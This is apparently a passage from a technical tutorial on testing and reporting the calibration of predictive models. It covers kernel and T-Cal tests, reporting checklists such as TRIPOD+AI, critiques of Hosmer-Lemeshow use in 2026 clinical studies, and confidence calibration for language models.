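If the model is calibrated, the errors have no systematic direction and the average differs from zero only by chance. If it is miscalibrated, cases with similar predictions tend to have errors in the same direction, which makes the average positive. Cases 11 and 21 of the 30 both have the prediction (0.8, 0.2, 0), but the first belongs to class 2 and the second to class 3. Their error vectors are (−0.8, 0.8, 0) and (−0.8, −0.2, 1), and the products of their entries add up to 0.64 − 0.16 + 0 = 0.48. The pair raises the average because the model overrated class 1 both times.

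For suitable kernels, the true average is zero only if the model has full-vector calibration, so the test will detect any violation once the sample is large enough. Widmann and colleagues derive p-values from very conservative bounds that hold for any sample size and from large-sample approximations. The resampling procedure above also gives a p-value.

This test can detect the six-orderings model's errors. With the kernel e^(−d/0.1), which weights each pair of predictions by the distance d between them, the true average is 0.0024. If the kernel falls off ten times more slowly, the average drops to 0.0003, because the test then mixes predictions with errors in opposite directions. A kernel that is too narrow leaves too few pairs to compare. The kernel therefore plays much the same role as bin width, and the analyst should choose it before looking at the outcomes.

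### T-Cal and the limits of any test

Lee, Huang, Hassani and Dobriban asked how small an error any test can detect. Their 2023 paper *T-Cal* returns to binning, but groups whole predicted vectors. The test computes the squared gap in each bin, subtracts the part due to chance, much as the corrected estimate described earlier does, and rejects calibration if the total is too large.

*T-Cal: An Optimal Test for the Calibration of Predictive Models* proves that no test can work without some assumption about the true frequencies. If those can jump arbitrarily between neighbouring predictions, a miscalibrated model can look exactly like a calibrated one in any finite sample. T-Cal is minimax optimal when the frequencies change smoothly, which means that, in the worst case, the smallest error it can detect is within a constant factor of the smallest that any test can detect.

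With K classes and n cases, the smallest detectable error is proportional to

n^(−2s/(4s + K − 1)),

where s describes how smooth the frequencies are. For s = 1, which roughly means that similar predictions have similar true frequencies, halving the detectable error takes 5.7 times as many cases with two classes and about 90 times as many with ten. The number of bins should depend on s, which nobody knows in practice, so Lee and colleagues also provide a version that combines several bin sizes at a small cost in power.

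The guarantee covers the worst case, so a simpler test can have more power against a particular error. If a model is overconfident in every class, the log-odds test estimates only two numbers per class and usually detects the overconfidence with much less data.

### Choosing a test

The sample sizes below are rough guides for external validation, since power depends on the size and shape of the error.

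| Test | Null hypothesis | Classes | Sample size |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cox | Intercept 0 and slope 1 on the log-odds scale | Two | Needs relatively few cases, because it estimates only two numbers |
| Spiegelhalter | The yes/no definition, checked through the Brier score | Two | In small samples, replace the normal approximation with resampling |
| GiViTI | The yes/no definition, checked with a smooth curve | Two | Hundreds of cases for large errors, well over 2,000 for slight ones |
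| E-value | The yes/no definition | Two | Preferably more than 2,000 |
| Resampling | Full-vector calibration, checked through the chosen measure | Any | Valid at any size; power depends on the measure |
| Log-odds likelihood ratio | Every shift and slope equals 1 | Three or more | Many cases in every class |
| Kernel | Full-vector calibration | Any | Rises steeply with the number of classes if the errors have no simple pattern |
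| T-Cal | Full-vector calibration, assuming smooth frequencies | Two or a few | For half the detectable error, about 6 times as many cases with two classes and 90 times with ten |

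## Carrying out and reporting an assessment

There are so many measures and tests that an evaluator can usually find one that makes a model look good, and the best protection is to choose the method before seeing the outcomes.

### An order of work

1. State the decision that the probabilities will inform, and choose the definition of calibration that fits it.
2. Set aside data that played no part in fitting, tuning or recalibrating the model, preferably from the setting where people will use it.
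3. Fix the bins, the subgroups and the smallest error that would matter, and check that the sample is large enough to reveal such an error.
4. Draw a reliability diagram with intervals, and a histogram of the predictions.
5. Estimate the size of the error, with an interval.
6. Run a test only if someone needs a yes/no answer.
7. Repeat steps 4 and 5 in each subgroup.
8. Add a proper score and a measure of discrimination, which is how well the predictions separate events from non-events.

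*Performance evaluation of predictive AI models to support medical decisions* (Van Calster, Collins and colleagues, 2024) works through an example that covers most of these steps. The ADNEX model estimates the probability that an ovarian tumour is malignant, which surgeons can use to choose between advanced and conservative surgery. A common threshold for advanced surgery is 10%, which means accepting up to nine unnecessary advanced operations for each cancer treated. Clinicians from several countries gave thresholds between 5% and 40%. The yes/no definition therefore fits this use, and errors in predictions within that range matter most.

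The developers fitted ADNEX to 5,909 patients recruited between 1999 and 2012. The test data came from 894 women recruited between 2015 and 2019, of whom 434 had cancer. With ten groups and a sample of this size, even a perfectly calibrated model would typically have an ECE of about 0.034 by chance, so an error of one or two percentage points would be hard to detect.

The actual error was larger. The calibration curve ran above the diagonal almost everywhere, so the predicted risks were too low. They added up to about 353 cancers, but 434 occurred, a ratio of 1.23 (95% interval 1.17 to 1.29). The calibration slope was 0.93 (0.83 to 1.05), which is not clear evidence that the risks were too extreme or too moderate.

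A test would add little here because the interval for the ratio already excludes 1. Tests are more useful when a rule depends on the result, such as a hospital's agreement to recalibrate a model whenever it fails a yearly check. Otherwise, as Lane notes, modern practice is to use the p-value to understand the data, without rejecting the null hypothesis outright.

To check calibration in subgroups, Van Calster and colleagues drew separate calibration curves by menopausal status. Lane describes a "grouping diagram" that can also reveal subgroups that weren't specified in advance. It uses the cases' features to split each bin into two groups, choosing the split that makes the groups' observed frequencies differ most. This search will always find some difference, so any subgroup it finds needs checking on new data.

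The usual measure of discrimination is the AUROC, the area under the receiver operating characteristic curve. It equals the probability that a randomly chosen case with the event has a higher prediction than a randomly chosen case without it. A value of 0.5 means no discrimination and 1 means perfect. ADNEX had an AUROC of 0.91. Dividing all its probabilities by 100 would leave the AUROC unchanged, but no woman would reach the 10% threshold.

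The Brier score is a proper score, but its value depends on how common the event is. A constant prediction at the event rate scores 0.25 if the rate is 50% and about 0.01 if it is 1%. (Van Calster and colleagues give 0.09 for the 1% rate, but that is the value for a rate of 10%.) The scaled Brier score removes most of this difficulty. It is 1 minus the model's score divided by the constant prediction's score, so 0 means the model does no better than the constant prediction and 1 means its predictions are perfect.

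A miscalibrated model can still improve decisions. Compared with advanced surgery for everyone, using ADNEX with a 10% threshold would spare 296 women with benign tumours that surgery but miss 20 cancers. A 10% threshold implies that missing one cancer is as bad as performing nine unnecessary operations. Avoiding 296 unnecessary operations therefore offsets about 33 missed cancers, 13 more than the model misses. Net benefit, which expresses this comparison as a share of all patients, is 0.443 for the model and 0.428 for advanced surgery for everyone.

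Van Calster and colleagues then recalibrated the model, which improved its calibration and all its strictly proper scores but lowered its accuracy, the share of correct classifications, at the 10% threshold. Higher probabilities put more women over the threshold, so the model caught more cancers but also gave more false alarms. Accuracy counts both kinds of mistake equally, so it fell even though the change suits a decision in which a missed cancer is nine times as bad as a false alarm.

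### What to report with each figure

| Figure | What readers need with it |
|---|---|
| Any figure | The definition of calibration; the number of cases and events; whether any of the cases helped to fit, tune or recalibrate the model |
| ECE | Which probability it uses; the number and type of bins; the treatment of ties; absolute or squared gaps; an average or a sum over classes; an interval and the noise floor |
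| Reliability diagram | Cases per bin, or the smoothing method; intervals; a histogram of predictions |
| HL or other test | The statistic, degrees of freedom and p-value; the number of groups, the grouping rule and the software; power against the smallest error that matters |
| Intercept and slope | Intervals; whether the intercept comes from a fit with the slope fixed at 1 |
| Brier score | The single or doubled scale; the event rate or the scaled score |
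| Subgroup result | Cases and events in the subgroup; the number of subgroups checked |

A full statement can still be short: "confidence ECE 0.031 (95% interval 0.025 to 0.037), 15 equal-size bins, 10,000 held-out cases, noise floor 0.012".

Papers are often least clear about which data they used, partly because "validation" is used in two ways. In machine learning it can mean the data for tuning a model, while in medicine it usually means the data for judging one. The *TRIPOD+AI statement* (Collins, Moons and colleagues, 2024) therefore recommends calling the second kind "evaluation data".

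A calibration slope of 1 is evidence of good calibration only on new data. In *Prediction models for prolonged air leak after pulmonary surgery*, a review of models for a complication of lung surgery, Du, Zhang and colleagues (2026) list slopes for only two models. Both slopes are 1 on the development data, where fitting guarantees that value, so they provide no evidence of good calibration. One of the two models also has a slope of 0.874 from external validation.

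*The role of systemic immune-inflammation Index*, a study of severe pneumonia in children, reports a Hosmer-Lemeshow statistic of 13.588 with a p-value of 0.19 on its development data. That p-value matches ten degrees of freedom. If the test used ten groups, it should have had eight degrees of freedom, and the p-value would be 0.09. Readers can't tell whether the reported p-value is correct without knowing the number of groups.

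### What medical guidelines recommend

TRIPOD+AI is a 27-item checklist for reporting studies that develop or evaluate medical prediction models. It covers much of the table above. Under the checklist, researchers should justify the sample size, explain how they divided the data and give the number of participants and events in each analysis. They should name and justify every performance measure and plot, and report results with confidence intervals, including for important subgroups.

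The checklist mentions neither the HL test nor ECE. Its glossary recommends assessing calibration by plotting a smooth curve fitted to the individual data. But Collins and colleagues stress that the checklist is about transparent reporting and does not prescribe methods, so a study could follow it and still rely on the HL test alone.

Van Calster and colleagues do take a position on methods. They call the HL test "outdated" and give three reasons:

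- Researchers use non-significant results to claim good calibration, even in small samples.
- In a very large study, a significant result may reflect trivial miscalibration.
- Neither the statistic nor the p-value shows the size or direction of the error.

They criticize ECE less strongly, but point out that it depends on the grouping and that people with very different predictions can end up in the same group. The integrated calibration index replaces the groups with a smooth curve, so it depends on the smoothing method instead. No single summary can show that a model overestimates some risks and underestimates others, so they consider a calibration plot with confidence intervals the key tool.

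*Evaluation of performance measures in predictive artificial intelligence models* (2025) lists four essentials: the AUROC, a calibration plot, a measure of clinical usefulness such as net benefit, and a plot of the predictions for each outcome. The journal version appeared in *The Lancet Digital Health* in December 2025.

The first two objections to the HL test apply to any test of perfect calibration, so replacing it with a more powerful test would not answer them. The guidance concerns yes/no outcomes, and its advice to rely on plots is sound for them. For a classifier with 1,000 classes, inspecting a plot for every class is impractical, so an evaluator needs numerical summaries to decide which classes to plot.

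### Medical practice in 2026

Published studies often don't follow this advice. Of the 26 air leak models that Du and colleagues reviewed, only about ten had a calibration assessment, mostly an HL test. All ten HL tests on the development data were non-significant. One had a p-value of 0.986, but that model was developed on 82 patients, about 15 of whom had a prolonged air leak. Ten groups would have averaged one or two events each, so the test could have missed very large errors.

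Du and colleagues warn about this lack of power and ask future studies to report calibration plots, slopes and Brier scores. He, Tian and colleagues (2026) give a similar warning in *Risk Prediction Models for New Vertebral Fracture After Vertebral Augmentation*, which reviewed 29 models from 24 studies. Only three studies included external validation, and none reported following TRIPOD. Among the studies reviewed in *In-hospital mortality risk prediction models for patients with acute coronary syndrome*, six used the HL test, four gave a calibration slope and five gave no information about calibration.

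Two studies from 2026 show how much the reporting can vary. *The prognostic value of DIC score combined with lactate* reports HL p-values of 0.291, 0.373 and 0.875 for its main model on three outcomes, and presents them as evidence of "excellent calibration". For deaths, the HL statistic was 9.65 with 409 patients. By the limit given earlier, the ECE on the HL groups could be as high as 0.077, which is large when only 13% of the patients died. The study's calibration curves show that the highest predicted risks were somewhat too high.

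Ahongjiang, Abudukaiyoumu and colleagues (2026), in *Association between the perivascular fat attenuation index and CCTA-defined anatomically significant left*, had a similar HL result for a model of narrowed heart arteries, with a p-value of 0.354 for 160 patients. But they noted that the test has limited power and depends on the grouping, so they added other measures:

| Measure | Result |
|---|---|
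| Calibration intercept | 0.02 (95% interval −0.46 to 0.50) |
| Calibration slope | 1.41 (1.00 to 1.83) |
| Brier score | 0.111 |
| Scaled Brier score | 0.557 |

The slope suggests that the predicted risks are too moderate, which the HL test did not detect. Ahongjiang and colleagues conclude that the model needs recalibration on local data before anyone uses it elsewhere. The interval for the intercept includes 0.50, which would mean odds about 65% higher than predicted, so 160 patients are too few to rule out a serious overall error.

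The slope of 1.41 is puzzling, however. It should be exactly 1 on the fitting data, and overfitting usually pushes it below 1 on new data. A reader can't interpret it without knowing which predictions it came from.

Other studies supplement or replace the HL test. *A radiomics–deep learning nomogram integrating intratumoral and peritumoral DCE-MRI features* reports an HL p-value of 0.115 on its test data, with a calibration slope of 0.818 and an intercept of 0.328, and recommends recalibration. *Machine learning–based prognostic prediction and subphenotype identification in trauma-induced coagulopathy* replaces the HL test with a calibration curve and an ECE of 0.119 for 260 patients. If it used ten bins, the noise floor would be about 0.06, so part of that ECE may be noise.

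### When results disagree

The confidence ECE can be low even when one class is badly calibrated. Suppose a model gives a certain class as its top answer in 200 of 10,000 cases, always with 90% confidence, but is right only 60% of the time. This adds at most 0.006 to the confidence ECE, and underconfidence in other classes may cancel it out.

The next step is to plot the class separately and count its cases. With 200 cases, chance could not plausibly explain such a gap. With only ten, a correctly calibrated model would get six or fewer right about 1% of the time, so one such result among 100 classes would be unremarkable. If the error is real, the remedy is to recalibrate with a method that can adjust each class separately, then check the result on new data.

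A significant HL test with a tiny ECE usually means that the sample is large. With 50,000 new cases and ten groups, an ECE of 0.01 or more will always produce a significant result. The evaluator should then compare the gaps near the decision threshold with the smallest error that matters. If the gaps are smaller, the evaluator can leave the model unchanged.

The lowest-risk groups are worth checking first, though. Suppose 1,000 of 10,000 patients have a predicted risk of 0.1%, so we expect one event among them, but ten occur. This adds only 0.0009 to the ECE but 81 to the HL statistic. The large HL contribution is warranted because the true risk is about ten times the predicted one.

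Researchers sometimes blame a low HL p-value on sample size when the sample is too small for that explanation. *A parsimonious nomogram for individualized prediction of 1-year functional outcome after STN-DBS*, a study of brain stimulation for Parkinson's disease, reports an HL p-value of 0.031 from 184 patients. It cites the test's sensitivity to sample size and grouping, and relies mainly on a calibration curve with a mean absolute error of 0.062. Preferring the curve is reasonable, but an average error of six percentage points may be large enough to matter.

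Wang, Ye and colleagues (2026), in *Development and internal validation of a prediction model for early identification*, make a similar argument about the sepsis model mentioned earlier. They attribute its p-value of 0.002 on 471 validation patients largely to the test's sensitivity. With eight degrees of freedom, that p-value corresponds to an HL statistic of about 24. Chance would contribute about ten of that on held-out data with ten groups. The rest is compatible with typical gaps of up to about nine percentage points between predicted and observed rates, so the size of the errors deserves a closer look.

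The opposite conflict, a non-significant HL test with a large ECE, suggests a small sample. The evaluator should compare the ECE with its noise floor and check its interval. If the interval includes errors that would change decisions, the evaluator should collect more data. In a large sample, this conflict cannot arise if both figures use the same groups and predictions, because the HL statistic limits how large the ECE can be.

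A similar check can reveal inconsistent results in a paper. *A Cross‐Nationally Validated Nomogram for Cardiometabolic Multimorbidity in Overweight/Obese Older Adults* describes a model fitted to Chinese data and tested on an American cohort. In that cohort, the HL test gave a p-value of 0.577, but there were 51% more events than predicted and the slope was 0.670. The researchers sensibly gave more weight to the excess events and the slope, and concluded that the model underestimates risk there.

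Yet the two sets are hard to reconcile. The HL statistic must be at least (O − E)²/E, where O is the total number of observed events and E the total expected. Here O is 1.514 × E and the statistic is 6.632, so E can't be more than about 25. Unless the external cohort had that few expected events, the HL test must have used different predictions, perhaps from a model refitted to the American data.

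Adjusting the intercept then brought the ratio of observed to expected events to exactly 1, as it always does on the data used for the adjustment. The slope stayed at 0.670, so correcting the spread of the risks would require re-estimating the slope too.

Finally, a model can have good calibration but almost no discrimination. Suppose half the patients get a predicted risk of 8% and half get 12%, and both match the observed rates. The ECE is zero, but the AUROC is only 0.56 and the scaled Brier score is 0.004. A histogram shows that the predictions barely differ, probably because the features contain little information about the outcome or the model uses them poorly. Recalibration can't help, so the next step is to look for better features or a better model. If neither exists, giving every patient the same predicted risk would work almost as well.

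### Language models

For a language model, the usual check is confidence calibration, with "the answer is right" as the event. But the confidence can come from several places:

- In a multiple-choice test, it can be the probability that the model assigns to the letter of its chosen option.
- The evaluator can ask the model to state how sure it is, for example as a percentage.
- The evaluator can ask the same question several times and use the share of answers that agree.

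These methods can give different confidences for the same answer, so a reported ECE describes both a model and the method used to obtain its confidences. Each method also affects the ECE estimate. Stated confidences tend to be round numbers, which creates ties. Asking a question ten times gives only multiples of 10%, and if the underlying agreement rate is 70%, the measured rate would vary by about 14 percentage points from one set of ten to the next. That noise spreads out the confidences and can make a model look more overconfident than it is.

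Recent papers also use different estimators. *Human-Alignment, Calibration, and Activation Patterns in Large Language Model Uncertainty* (2026) uses the monotone sweep, while *Confidence Calibration in Large Language Models* (2026) adds the signed difference between mean confidence and accuracy. A ranking that mixes ECEs from papers that use different estimators, questions or ways of obtaining confidence would mean little.

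Even a carefully computed confidence ECE can be zero when a model is miscalibrated on individual topics. Suppose a model states 80% confidence for every answer and is right on 95% of geography questions and 65% of medical ones. If the test has equal numbers of both, the ECE is zero, although the confidence is off by 15 percentage points on each topic. The ECE also depends on how the evaluator treats questions the model declines to answer. Excluding them may be reasonable, but the report should include the number excluded.

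Free-form answers need a grader, whose mistakes affect the result. If the grader wrongly rejects 5% of correct answers and makes no other mistakes, a model perfectly calibrated at 80% will appear right only 76% of the time. Checking a sample of grades by hand gives an estimate of the grader's error rate.

Class-wise checks rarely apply to free-form answers because there is no fixed list of classes. "Canberra" may be the right answer to one question and irrelevant to all the others, so there are too few cases to compare its predicted probability with its frequency. Its probability can also be split between different wordings, such as "Canberra" and "It's Canberra". Multiple-choice letters recur, but "B" means something different in each question. A class-wise check on the letters could show that a model assigns too much probability to one position, but not which subjects its probabilities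 are wrong for.

Class-wise calibration makes sense when a language model sorts texts into fixed categories, such as types of customer complaint. For open questions, the nearest substitute is checking confidence separately by topic, language or type of question. If one claim matters most, the evaluator can turn it into a yes/no question, such as whether a medical note describes a drug allergy, and ask the model for the probability of a yes in every case. The binary ECE and the tests for yes/no events then apply.
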